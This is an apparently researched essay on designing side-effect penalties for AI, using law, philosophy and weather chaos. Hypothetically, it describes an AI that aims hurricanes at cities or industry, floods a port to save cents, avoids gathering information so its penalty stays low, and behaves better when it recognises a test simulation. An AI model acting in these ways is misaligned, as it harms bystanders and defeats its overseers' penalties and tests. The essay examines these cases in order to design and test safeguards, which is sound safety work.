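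In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size.

The probability of harm, P, depends on who estimates it. Suppose cancelling a seeding flight costs $20,000 and a flood would cost $50 million. If a crew can say only that the flight raises the chance of a flood by one in 100,000, the expected loss is $500, and the crew may fly. If a forecaster can tell that this particular flight raises the chance by one in 100, the expected loss is $500,000, and the forecaster must cancel.

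The law does hold the second forecaster to the better estimate. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, holds everyone to at least the knowledge of a reasonable person and requires those who know more to use what they know.

An English case, *Stokes v. Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), applied the same principle to an employer. A man who had worked for years with mineral oil died of scrotal cancer. The factory's doctor knew that the oil could cause this disease but had not warned the workers or arranged regular examinations. The judge held the company liable, explaining that an employer who has more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

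On this approach, someone who knew that starting a data centre's pumps on Tuesday would flood a port, but that starting them on Wednesday would not, would have to wait until Wednesday. Waiting a day is a small burden, and the port is very valuable. The duty would not require leaving the building uncooled. It would apply even though an ordinary operator could start the pumps on Tuesday without being at fault.

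The duty usually covers only a person's own conduct. In most American states, a passer-by who sees a stranger walking towards a cliff has no legal duty to shout. A superb forecaster who foresaw a natural hurricane would likewise not be negligent for staying silent, unless a special relationship, such as a contract, required a warning. In this respect, negligence law resembles a side-effect penalty that uses an inaction baseline.

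### Does the duty discourage learning?

People may prefer not to know something if knowing it creates duties. Defence lawyers drew roughly that lesson from Rapid City, where a scientist suggested that the crew cancel its second flight and the suggestion became an embarrassment.

In November 1980, a storm off Massachusetts killed several lobster fishermen. A NOAA weather buoy in the area had a faulty wind sensor, and in *Brown v. United States* the men's families argued that the agency had encouraged crews to rely on the buoy and then neglected it. A trial judge agreed, but an appeal court reversed the ruling in 1986, holding that the law protected the government from such claims. Had the first ruling stood, NOAA would have been liable for maintaining the buoy badly, though it would have owed the families nothing if it had never measured the wind there.

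In 1993, Oregon gave companies some protection against having their own environmental audits used against them in court, because legislators worried that companies would otherwise stop looking for problems. Many other states later passed similar laws.

Courts can also ask what a person should have found out. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast a forecast of the bad weather, but the tugs had no working receivers. One of the captains testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Hand held these owners liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution.

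Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) makes the economic argument that people can benefit from staying ignorant of a risk if courts judge them only by what they actually knew. That incentive to stay ignorant disappears if courts also penalize people for failing to learn what was worth learning, or if people have to pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were.

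The remedy works best when everyone can see how much it was reasonable to learn. A radio cost little, and the forecast was already on the air. It is much harder to say how many instruments an operator should buy to follow the effects of its own heat through the atmosphere, particularly if no one has ever done so. An AI whose penalty rises with its foresight could have a similar reason to leave its instruments off.

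### ENMOD and hostile weather

International law's rule on deliberately changing the weather considers the purpose of the change as well as its scale. The rule has a military background. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and turn enemy supply routes to mud. *Make It Rain* (Harper, 2017) describes how officials came to see weather control as a tool of the state that could provide water for allies and "too much or no water for our enemies". In another secret project in 1967, called GROMET, aircraft seeded clouds over India to relieve a drought.

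The Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977. Its members promise not to make "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification to destroy, damage or injure another member. The treaty covers only techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes and have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. In accompanying notes, the negotiators took "widespread" to mean an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season, and "severe" to mean serious or significant disruption or harm to life, resources or other assets.

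Under these tests, seeding clouds over an enemy's roads differs from seeding them over an ally's fields, even if the crews use the same flares in the same kind of cloud. Sending hurricanes at other countries to wreck their industry would clearly qualify if a member state did it, because a hurricane easily covers several hundred square kilometres and the destruction would be the means to the state's goal. Ordinary cooling of a data centre would not qualify, even if the storms that followed were just as large, because nobody would be manipulating the weather deliberately.

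The treaty explicitly exempts peaceful uses. Suppose the United States seeded a hurricane to protect New Orleans, knowing the storm would then turn towards Tampico, Mexico. The manipulation would be deliberate, and the damage would be severe and foreseen. But because the purpose would be to protect New Orleans, the act would probably fall outside the ban, and Mexico would have to rely on other rules of international law.

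## Does it matter whether an effect was caused, foreseen or intended?

Under ENMOD, whether a government may send a hurricane towards a neighbour depends partly on why it does so. A side-effect penalty could follow the same principle and penalize an AI more for a hurricane it aimed than for one that followed from ordinary cooling. The designer couldn't distinguish these cases by whether the AI caused or foresaw the hurricane, because a good enough forecaster does both in each case. Intent does distinguish them, but a penalty on intended effects alone would let the AI knowingly flood a port for a trivial saving.

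### How a storm can depend on a butterfly that didn't make it likelier

An ordinary cause makes its effect more likely, and the effect would not have happened without it. Some events have only the first feature. Sunrise is more likely when a rooster crows, for example, but the sun would still rise if the rooster were silent. The philosopher Brett Park argues in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* that chaos produces the opposite case, in which an effect would not have happened without an event that did not change its probability.

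Suppose a butterfly in Brazil flaps its wings, and a month later a tornado hits a town in Texas. Now keep the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was and change only the butterfly. It could have flapped in countless slightly different ways, or kept still in countless slightly different ways. Some of each lead to the tornado, and chaos mixes them so finely that the proportion is the same in both groups. After enough time,

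P(tornado | flap) ≈ P(tornado | no flap) ≈ P(tornado)

The butterfly's flap doesn't change the probability of a tornado, but the tornado that followed still depended on it in one sense. A tornado in a given town at a given moment is extremely rare. If the butterfly had kept still, the weather would have been another random draw from the same climate, and that draw would almost certainly not have included this tornado.

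A sneeze in London just before the tornado lands doesn't change the odds of the tornado either, but only because the tornado is coming whether or not anyone sneezes. Park thinks it would be odd to treat the butterfly's flap and the sneeze alike.

Philosophers who define a cause as an event that makes its effect more likely conclude that the butterfly in the butterfly effect caused nothing. *Does butterfly affect?* takes a similar view and compares the butterfly to a speck of dust that freezes a pot of supercooled water. In a dusty room, another speck would have frozen the water a moment later. A reader objected that this example isn't chaotic, because the water ends up frozen whichever speck lands first. Chaos is more like Christiano's hurricane, which depends on whether the number of small events is odd or even. Changing any one event reverses the outcome, so each event is a cause, and the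 only mistake is to single one out as the cause.

Park concludes that "cause" has no settled meaning here. People use the word to find ways of controlling things, and in everyday life an effect that depends on an act is usually one that the act made predictably more likely. Nobody had to decide which of these two features makes an act a cause until they considered chaotic systems, where an effect can depend on an act that didn't make it predictably more likely.

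Neither meaning of "cause" helps a designer much. If dependence is enough, within weeks the AI has caused nearly every storm on Earth. If the AI must change a storm's odds to cause it, it has caused none of them, but only while nobody can forecast the effects of its acts. Park accepts that the exact details of the flap and the exact state of the air would together make the tornado certain, but thinks that exploiting this would take "god-like" powers of prediction. Forecasting two weeks ahead takes much less predictive power. Within those two weeks, an AI with such a forecast changes the odds by its own estimate, so under either meaning it causes both the hurricanes it deliberately directs and those it sets off as side effects.

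### Cluelessness, and what cures it

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used the same kind of dependence to argue against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Most results of any act are too far in the future for anyone to foresee. If whether an act is right depends on those results, people have almost no idea what they ought to do.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates the worry with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is then a consequence of the help.

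Such effects spread through each generation instead of fading, and the good and bad ones don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects of one unit each, and each is as likely to be good as bad, the total is typically about 80 units away from zero, while the old lady's safe crossing might be worth one unit.

Greaves replies that people should judge acts by the results they can expect. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The two stories cancel out when comparing expected values, so people can decide based on the effects they foresee.

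Lenman objected that this relies on treating possibilities as equally likely just because no evidence favours either, which can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the next book from a shelf might give it a one-half chance of being red, because it is either red or not, or a one-tenth chance, because there are ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle can't hold without restriction, but thinks it clearly works for the matched stories. We have a better reason to trust it for the distant weather, because the mixing that Park describes evens out the probabilities.

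If an AI can foresee the weather and knows that starting the pumps on Tuesday will flood a port but starting them on Wednesday won't, it has no matching story about Wednesday to offset the flood, so the flood counts against Tuesday. Greaves treats an effect as foreseeable whenever the choice shifts its probability in a definite way, even if the effect remains very unlikely. The reply therefore applies only to weather the AI can't forecast.

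Within that range, an AI that maximized expected good would have to take the storms into account. Suppose it can choose among ten pump schedules, and the number of people killed by later storms varies between them with a standard deviation of 100. Under the best schedule, storms would kill on average about 150 fewer people than under one picked at random, which matters far more than the cost of cooling the building. If the AI's values and forecasts are right, it ought to choose the schedule that leads to fewer storm deaths, but people want side-effect penalties because they can't yet count on its values being right.

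A predictor that foresees a storm may not foresee what follows from it. Greaves illustrates a harder problem, "complex cluelessness", with charities that hand out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't simply cancel out. An AI that spared a port would face similar questions about the people it saved. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that there is no sound distinction between simple and complex cases, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem even for people who can't forecast storms.

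### A ban on causing harm forbids almost everything

In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that non-consequentialists face an even bigger problem. Many non-consequentialists believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that saving one person doesn't make up for killing another. These beliefs explain why a driver must not run over one person to reach five others who are drowning.

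Suppose somebody offers you a dollar to shake a box containing two magic dice. A low total will save a stranger's life, and any other total will kill a stranger. On the usual non-consequentialist view, you should refuse. MacAskill and Mogensen think that driving to the supermarket is much the same, because it changes who is born, and those people will go on to cause some fatal crashes and prevent about as many others. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented, a trip that causes 100 deaths and prevents 100 has a score of −100. The benefit of getting groceries can't outweigh that, so the safest course is to stay as still as possible.

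MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd, and therefore doubt the beliefs that led to it. *Chaos and Constraints* (Nye, 2014) had reached a similar conclusion by considering the weather. Even a hermit who only tends a garden will set off some deadly tornadoes and prevent others, so a ban on causing harm would require the hermit to starve. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos a red herring, partly because non-chaotic systems can also be sensitive to small changes, and partly because chaotic systems keep to an overall pattern.

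Some side-effect penalties have the same structure as this ban. In the two-town example, relative reachability penalized ordinary cooling for the ruin of town B but gave no credit for the survival of town A. If the penalty's weight were large enough, the AI would do nothing in this case too.

Most of the proposed reasons for disregarding some of an action's effects depend on ignorance. Lenman would have people disregard any effect that a conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can say how unlikely an effect has to be before it stops mattering. If a certain small chance of killing one person is low enough to ignore, the same chance of killing a million people surely isn't. An AI that foresees a flood can't use ignorance as an excuse.

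Another suggestion is that people aren't responsible for harm that occurs through somebody else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen offer the counterexample of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The suggestion doesn't apply to hurricanes anyway, because once the pumps start, the port can flood without anyone making another choice.

A more promising reply is that driving to the shops leaves nobody worse off in expectation. Before the trip, each stranger is as likely to gain from it as to lose, so nobody has grounds for complaint. MacAskill and Mogensen test this reply by imagining a town that considers buying an ambulance driven by an AI. The AI will run over a pedestrian whenever it must to save a larger number of patients on board. Every resident would be safer on average, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance.

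That example seems disturbing only because the machine drives on when it has predicted whom it will kill. Ordinary ambulances may also hit a pedestrian once in a while, and towns use them because they make residents safer. If the prediction is the problem, the reply still works for a shopper, who never knows who will be harmed, but not for an AI that can predict which port its pumps will flood. The AI's own forecast is that the people in that port will be worse off.

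MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different reply. The argument for sitting still assumes that an act's intended benefits are small and near, like the milk. Someone who works to improve the whole long-term future, for instance by preventing human extinction, has benefits to weigh against the distant harms. They admit this is extremely demanding for people, since every act would have to serve that future. For an AI, this reply would amount to permission to reshape the world, which a side-effect penalty is supposed to prevent.

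### Foreseen but not intended

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, permits people to cause some harms they foresee. It usually requires that the act not be wrong in itself, that the person aim only at the good result, that the harm not be the means to that result, and that the good be enough to justify the harm. Under this doctrine, a pilot may bomb a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill some people nearby, but may not bomb those people to frighten the enemy into surrender.

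This doctrine fits the hurricane case well. The flooded port contributes nothing to the cooling when the AI cools its building normally, but the plan to send hurricanes at the industrial nations works by wrecking their factories.

A designer would need a test for intention that a computer can apply. The simplest is to ask whether the agent would have chosen the same act without the effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his own garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't start the fire without the insurance money, but would start it even if the car were going to survive. So he intended to get the money but didn't intend to destroy the car.

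This simple test fails if an agent has two reasons that are each enough on their own. The agent would still act if either one were removed, so neither seems to be intended. Ward and colleagues instead ask whether some other act would be just as good for the agent if it also produced the effect. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good. For an agent with several reasons, they look for the smallest set of effects that passes this test and count everything in it as intended. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax may intend all three, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation.

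Ward and colleagues build their definition of intention on earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. They say the earlier definition could count an effect as intended even when the agent didn't believe it could influence that effect.

The table applies the test to the data centre with the same invented task scores as before, and adds a case in which the AI benefits slightly from a flood.

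| What the AI does | Effect | Best alternative | Alternative's score now | Alternative's score if the effect came anyway | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims hurricanes at industry (0.95) | Factories wrecked | Cool normally | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Aims hurricanes at industry (0.95) | People killed | Cool normally | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| Cools normally (0.90) | Port flooded | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
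| Starts on Tuesday because the flood will make power cheaper (0.91) | Port flooded | Start on Wednesday | 0.90 | 0.91 | Yes |

The test distinguishes the attack from normal cooling even when the AI foresees every storm. It also detects an AI that steers by choosing among ordinary pump schedules, however small its gain.

The second row looks wrong, though. The AI needs the factories to stop, but their workers' deaths add nothing to its score, so it doesn't strictly intend them. Nye points out that a surgeon who cuts up a healthy person to save five patients doesn't strictly intend the death either, because the surgeon needs only the organs. A designer can accept this in the hurricane case, since a penalty on the wrecked factories would be enough to stop the attack.

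Nye has a more serious objection to rules that forbid only intended harm. Suppose you can save five dying patients either by taking one healthy person's organs or by driving over four people who are trapped on the road to some medicine. Under a rule against intended killing, you should drive over the four. An AI penalized only for intended effects would likewise flood four ports as a by-product to avoid flooding one on purpose.

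A penalty that counts only intended effects would also let an AI flood a port to save a few cents. Suppose electricity is slightly cheaper on Tuesday for reasons unrelated to the port. The AI starts the pumps on Tuesday, knowing that the port will flood and that waiting a day would save it. The AI doesn't intend the flood, so the penalty is zero. The flood isn't excusable under the doctrine of double effect, because the benefit must be proportionate to the harm, and under negligence law anyone who knew would be expected to wait. But to build the proportionality condition into the penalty, the designer has to put a value on the port, which penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

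Lawyers say a person has oblique, or indirect, intent when they don't want a consequence but know their action is almost certain to cause it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. A penalty that covered oblique intent would count Tuesday's flood. But an AI with excellent forecasts is also almost certain of all the storms that follow from normal cooling, so the penalty would count those too, and the AI would again do nothing.

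The formal test also requires either knowing what the AI values and believes, or changing its surroundings and watching whether its choice changes. Ward and colleagues use the second, behavioural version on language models and on agents trained by trial and error. They show that it matches the belief-based version if the agent always adapts optimally to such changes, which real systems may not do. Nobody can make a real hurricane come regardless of what the AI does, so an experiment with weather would have to be simulated.

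### Removing the reason to steer

A designer could try to train an AI that has no reason to form bad intentions, rather than try to detect them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, where people find it hard to say what state things should be in and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating them. Its main example is a video recommender that can earn more by making its users' tastes more predictable. Nobody wants to write down which tastes users ought to have.

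Their method changes how the AI scores its options. Let a be an act the AI is considering, let ā be a default act such as doing nothing, and let Z(ā) be the state of the delicate part if the AI took the default act. The AI then maximizes

U(a, Z(ā))

The agent gets credit for an act's direct effects, but it calculates that credit as if the delicate part would turn out the same way it would have under the default. For example, a recommender would choose videos as if its choices couldn't change anyone's tastes.

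For the data centre, the designer could declare the weather delicate, so that the AI would compare pump schedules as if none of them changed any storm. The score for the attack on industry would then fall from 0.95 to at most 0.90, the score for normal cooling, and lower still if aiming takes any extra effort. Normal cooling would still score 0.90, with no penalty, however well the AI can predict the resulting storms. The designer would also avoid the risk of choosing the wrong weight μ.

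Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that acts not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a hammer.

The weather is fairly stable in this sense. None of the 1,000 random disturbances to Hurricane Fiona reproduced the effect of the chosen one, and an act not aimed at changing the weather only replaces one set of storms with another from the same climate. But an AI that changes the climate itself can do enormous harm without aiming to. If the cheapest coolant caused an ice age, a path-specific objective would give the AI no reason to choose another. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't make an agent try to leave the delicate part alone, and that side effects on it may remain.

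The AI would also still flood the port on Tuesday to save a few cents. If Tuesday and Wednesday cost the same, it would ignore the flood it foresees when choosing between them. Path-specific objectives remove any incentive to use a forecast to spare people, along with the incentive to misuse it.

Farquhar and colleagues also explain that experiments can't establish how much of an act's benefit passes through the delicate part, except for effects within a single time step. The AI therefore has to calculate this from a causal model, and the incentive comes back if the model is wrong. For example, if the designer's list of weather variables left out sea temperature, the AI could gain by warming the sea to redirect a storm.

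### Looking for steering inside the system

In an online discussion of the hurricane case, Filan was most hopeful about examining an AI's internal workings. If researchers could tell which parts of the world a system was deliberately optimizing, they could check that the weather wasn't one of them. Filan thought this might first require a better understanding of what optimization is, and philosophical progress on what it means for something inside a mind to refer to something outside it.

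To show that an AI is steering storms deliberately, researchers would have to show that it predicts how its own acts will change the storms, and that these predictions affect which act it chooses. Finding a weather forecast inside the AI would not be enough, because an AI that cools buildings has good reasons to predict a heat wave. Deliberate steering may be easier to detect than many other hidden aims because it takes so much calculation. An AI that picks the one pump schedule in a thousand that sends a hurricane to a certain port has to compare something like a thousand forecasts. But an AI might run those forecasts for legitimate reasons, such as avoiding a flood, so researchers would also need to check what it does with the results.

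### Breakfast on election day

Armstrong and Levinstein test these intuitions with an election instead of a storm. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. They don't consider this high-impact, because an election that close "could be swung by all sorts of minor effects".

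On the dependence view, the choice of breakfast decided the election, but on the probability view it may not have, because if the voter is truly unpredictable, apricots are as likely to help Bob as Alice. Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities, both here and in their penalty. Their verdict is reasonable for an AI that can't predict the vote. If the AI can predict it, the many other things that might have swung the election matter much less, because the AI knows how they will turn out and can choose breakfast accordingly.

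Filan's version of the case removes the uncertainty. Without the AI, the voter would eat apricots and choose Alice. The voter would enjoy biscuits more, but would choose Bob after eating them. Filan expects existing penalties would typically make the AI serve apricots.

The test of intention gives a more natural answer. Suppose the AI serves biscuits because the voter likes them. If Bob were going to win even if the AI served apricots, it would still prefer to serve biscuits, so it didn't intend Bob's victory. A path-specific objective that treated the vote as delicate would also lead the AI to serve biscuits. But if the AI served biscuits to get Bob elected, his victory would count as intended under the test, and the path-specific objective would have removed that reason for serving them.

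Filan wasn't sure that biscuits were the right answer. An AI that decides many close calls could influence the world more than anyone would want, even if each decision looks harmless. Filan also discussed a variant, suggested by Armstrong, in which only this AI can make the better breakfast. Filan's instinct was that the AI should serve a normal breakfast in that case, which suggests that apricots may be right in the original case too.

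How serious this worry is depends on how many decisions there are and whether their effects push the same way. Suppose breakfasts decide 1,000 close elections. If the AI's effect on each is effectively random, one party typically ends up about 25 wins ahead of the other. If the AI deliberately gives one party a tenth of the elections and leaves the rest to chance, that party ends up about 100 ahead on average. With 100,000 elections, the random gap is about 250 and the deliberate one about 10,000. Random effects grow only with the square root of the number of decisions, while effects that all push the same way grow in proportion to it.

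Side effects can add up in one direction without anyone intending it. Suppose that people who enjoy their breakfast are slightly more likely to vote for the incumbent. A million kitchen robots that serve better breakfasts would then tilt every close election towards the incumbent. Each robot would pass the test of intention, and a path-specific objective wouldn't change what it served. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, elections are stable when a few robots each have their own habits, but may not be when a million robots share the same one.

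Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they do, though they call this a patch for one particular problem. It might stop the AIs from coordinating, but they could still have a large combined impact if each independently did the same low-impact task.

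## Whose forecast should the penalty use?

A side-effect penalty depends on a forecast of what an act will do, and the designer can choose whose forecast to use. In the online discussion where Filan traced the effects of a computer's heat, Krakovna suggested measuring impact with a world model as weak as a human's. Someone who takes a different route to work may change which people are born later, but nobody can predict who would be born after each route. A penalty based on a human-like model would therefore ignore such effects. Krakovna thought the alternative was to find a way to tell butterfly effects from other effects and treat the butterfly effects as if they would have happened without the AI.

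Krakovna doubted that a penalty should ignore butterfly effects, even if designers worked out how. People can't cause them on purpose, but a good enough forecaster can, so an AI could use the weather to do things that the penalty would otherwise prevent. But if the penalty counts butterfly effects, the AI can hardly act at all.

### Five designs and three cases

A designer has at least five options. The penalty could use the AI's best forecast, or one made with fixed, roughly human skill. It could ignore individual storms and count only large-scale statistics, such as the number and strength of storms. It could use the AI's best forecast for effects the AI is trying to cause and a weak forecast for all others. Or the AI could tell people what effects it foresees and let them decide.

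Three cases show how these options differ. In each, an AI cools a data centre and can predict where storms will go.

- The AI picks a pump schedule because it will send a storm to a city, where the damage would help the AI with its task.
- The AI picks the cheapest schedule for ordinary reasons, but foresees that it will send a storm to the city.
- A natural storm is heading for the city, and running the pumps for an extra hour at night would turn it away.

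| Forecast behind the penalty | Storm aimed at a city | Ordinary cooling that sends a storm to a city | Extra act that turns a storm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's best | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fixed human level | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Large-scale statistics only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weak for incidental effects, best for steering | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
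| The AI reports, people decide | People refuse | People can pick another day | People decide |

"Blocked" assumes a weight μ high enough that an act with the maximum penalty scores worse than doing nothing. "Allowed" means only that the penalty doesn't stop the act. An AI whose sole task is cooling has no reason to save the city unless someone asks it to.

Most people would want the AI never to aim a storm at a city. They would want it to cool the building, but to do so on another day if that would spare the city. Many would also want it to turn the natural storm away, though probably only after asking, because the diverted storm might hit somebody else.

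Published work supports some of the verdicts in the table. Krakovna pointed out that an AI could exploit an exemption for butterfly effects. Filan's hurricane case in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* shows that counting storms misses an attack that does not change how many there are. Lindner and colleagues expect a penalty to push good forecasters towards doing nothing. The other verdicts are inferences from how each design works.

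### The AI's best forecast

When the penalty uses the AI's best forecast, it penalizes ordinary cooling as heavily as an attack, as the example of the hurricane on a circle showed. It also blocks the rescue, because it counts good changes as well as bad ones.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses points for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while it worked, the penalty would discourage that too. Penalizing only harmful changes would avoid both mistakes, but the designer would then have to say which changes are harmful.

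A penalty based on the AI's own forecast also gives the AI a reason not to find out what its actions will do. Suppose cooling earns 0.9 and μ is 1. If the AI can't follow the effects of its pumps, R is about 0.001 and the AI keeps nearly all of the 0.9. If it first measures the air well enough to follow them, R rises to 1 and cooling scores −0.1, so the AI does nothing and earns 0. It would therefore give up nearly 0.9 in reward to avoid taking the measurements.

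People whose liability depends on what they know face a similar incentive, as Shavell argued. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2015) adds insurance to the problem. Information about a risk helps people avoid accidents, but it can also show that someone is a bad risk and will have to pay more for cover. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that information can leave society worse off on balance because of this second effect.

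The designer could remove the AI's incentive by having a separate system make the forecast, using instruments that the AI doesn't control. The penalty would then be the same whether or not the AI looked. But ordinary cooling would always incur the maximum penalty, so the AI would never cool the building.

### A forecast of human skill

A fixed human-level forecast also removes the incentive to stay ignorant and lets the AI cool the building, but it lets the AI aim hurricanes too. On the circle, a forecaster with human knowledge thinks a small push changes the chance of a hurricane by at most 0.001, even when the AI knows that the push will determine whether one occurs. With μ at 1, the penalty for sending a hurricane to a city is therefore at most 0.001, which is less than the 0.05 the AI gained by aiming hurricanes in the earlier example with invented scores.

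This penalty would still apply to crude methods. If the AI needed to heat a large area of ocean to move a storm, a human-level forecaster would expect the weather to change. The penalty fails when the AI can get the result it wants with a change so small that the human-level forecaster can't predict its effects.

Human forecasting also keeps improving, so the designer must decide whether to update the forecast the penalty uses. If it is updated, the penalty for the same small push rises from 0.001 to 0.1 after people cut their starting error a hundredfold, and to 1 after another hundredfold cut. Eventually the penalty prevents ordinary cooling. If the designer freezes the forecast at today's level, the penalty will one day exclude floods that any weather service could predict. Once weather services rely on AI forecasts, human skill may also be hard to define.

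A more serious problem is that people also fail to foresee many consequences that aren't chaotic. Suppose the AI works out that a new coolant will cause cancer in 20 years, and no scientist has discovered this. A human-level forecast leaves out the resulting deaths, so the penalty ignores them.

The designer could avoid this by making only the measurements less precise. The penalty would use everything the AI knows about chemistry, medicine and weather, but blur the starting state of the air by some amount, such as today's measurement error. That amount could stay the same as human forecasts improve. The forecast would still include the cancers, because they depend on the coolant's chemistry and not on the exact state of the wind. It would no longer show which town a storm hits because of one pump schedule. This is a better version of the human-level forecast, but it still misses storms that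 the AI aims with small pushes.

### Poison with unknown victims

Arbital raises a moral objection to any penalty that counts only foreseeable effects. Such a penalty seems to confuse what the AI knows with what happens in the world. It might, for example, allow an AI to release poison into the environment as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt.

The penalty should still count a harm that raises each person's risk only slightly, because the expected number of deaths still rises. Suppose a poison gives each of ten million people a one in 100,000 chance of dying. No individual's chance of death changes much, but about 100 people will die, and even a poor forecaster can work that out. An action that unpredictably changes when and where storms strike is different, because it isn't expected to add any deaths.

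However, the penalty detects the poison only if it tracks the right variable. About 100,000 of those ten million people might die in an ordinary year, and that number would vary by around 300 by chance. If the penalty tracks only total deaths, the extra 100 are hard to distinguish from this variation, and Armstrong and Levinstein's measure gives an R of only about 0.13. If it also tracks deaths from that poison, which would otherwise be zero, R is almost 1. A penalty on the expected number of deaths would count all 100 whichever variable it tracked.

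### Counting storms instead of following them

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has an argument that could justify ignoring individual storms. Imagine a row of billiard balls on a table without friction. A player hits the first ball at very slightly the wrong angle, so it hits the second slightly off centre, and so on down the row. If the balls are a distance L apart and have radius r, each collision multiplies the error in the angle by roughly

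L / 2r

When the balls are ten ball-widths apart, the error grows tenfold at each collision. An error of a billionth of a degree becomes a whole degree after nine collisions, and soon nobody can predict where the balls will go.

But the collisions don't change the total energy, so anyone who knew it at the start still knows it. The same is true of the number of balls and the size of the table. For a gas, the equivalent quantities are its energy, number of molecules and volume, which are enough to work out its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Wentworth proposes that in most complicated systems, chaos likewise destroys nearly all the information about the details, and only a summary remains useful to someone far away or far in the future. The length of that summary has to be found by experiment.

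For the atmosphere, that summary is roughly the climate. AI Impacts likewise argues that no intelligence can predict chaotic details far ahead, but that statistics may remain predictable. A penalty that counted only such statistics would allow ordinary cooling and still block an ice age. The statistics would have to be long-run averages, because short-run ones such as the number of storms next week are themselves chaotic. An AI that could predict that number might find that ordinary cooling would change it.

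Wentworth's argument applies to the distant future, whose details no one can predict. It doesn't justify ignoring next week's storms, because a good forecaster can predict much more about them than anyone could infer from the climate alone. An AI could aim one of those storms at a city without changing the climate.

One reader of Wentworth's argument pointed out that some details last because something preserves them. Living things copy their genes, for example, and people lock their belongings in their homes. Cities also preserve details, so a city destroyed by a storm stays in ruins even though the atmosphere loses all trace of the storm's path within weeks.

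The designer could add the share of storms that hit cities to the list of statistics. If 5% normally do, three or more hits in ten storms would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The added statistic would therefore reveal an AI that kept aiming storms at cities, but not one that aimed a single storm, because one hit could easily happen by chance.

### A weak forecast for accidents and a strong one for steering

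The fourth design uses the AI's best forecast for effects that played a part in its choice, and a blurred forecast for all others. It therefore needs a way to tell which effects the AI was choosing for. The tests of intention described earlier could do this for single acts.

A designer could also test the AI's behaviour over many simulated weeks. In half of them, the AI would get an accurate storm forecast for each pump schedule. In the other half, it would get forecasts that the designer had shuffled between schedules. The amount of steering towards a city is then

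S = P(hit | true forecasts) − P(hit | shuffled forecasts)

An AI that ignores where storms go makes the same choices with true forecasts as with shuffled ones, so S is zero however well it can predict storms. Now suppose an AI is choosing among 1,000 schedules with the goal of sending a storm to the city, and each schedule has an independent 1% chance of doing so. With true forecasts it can almost always find a schedule that works, but with shuffled forecasts its choice works only about 1% of the time, so S is about 0.99.

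An AI that uses weather forecasts for good reasons can still pass this test, unlike a search for forecasts inside the AI, because this changes S only if it makes hits on the city more or less common. However, an AI might recognize the simulation and behave better in it than outside.

Path-specific objectives are closely related to this design. They score an act as if the delicate part of the world were the same as under a default act. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated them with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth one point and the short path is worth ten, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path because it gets no credit for moving the person. If the person ends up in the river for some other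 reason, the agent takes the short path.

An AI with such an objective could also respond to natural storms, for instance by moving work to another building, but it would gain nothing by redirecting one.

An agent can cause a side effect even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated article recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed the change in users' tastes compared with ordinary training but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed their tastes a little.

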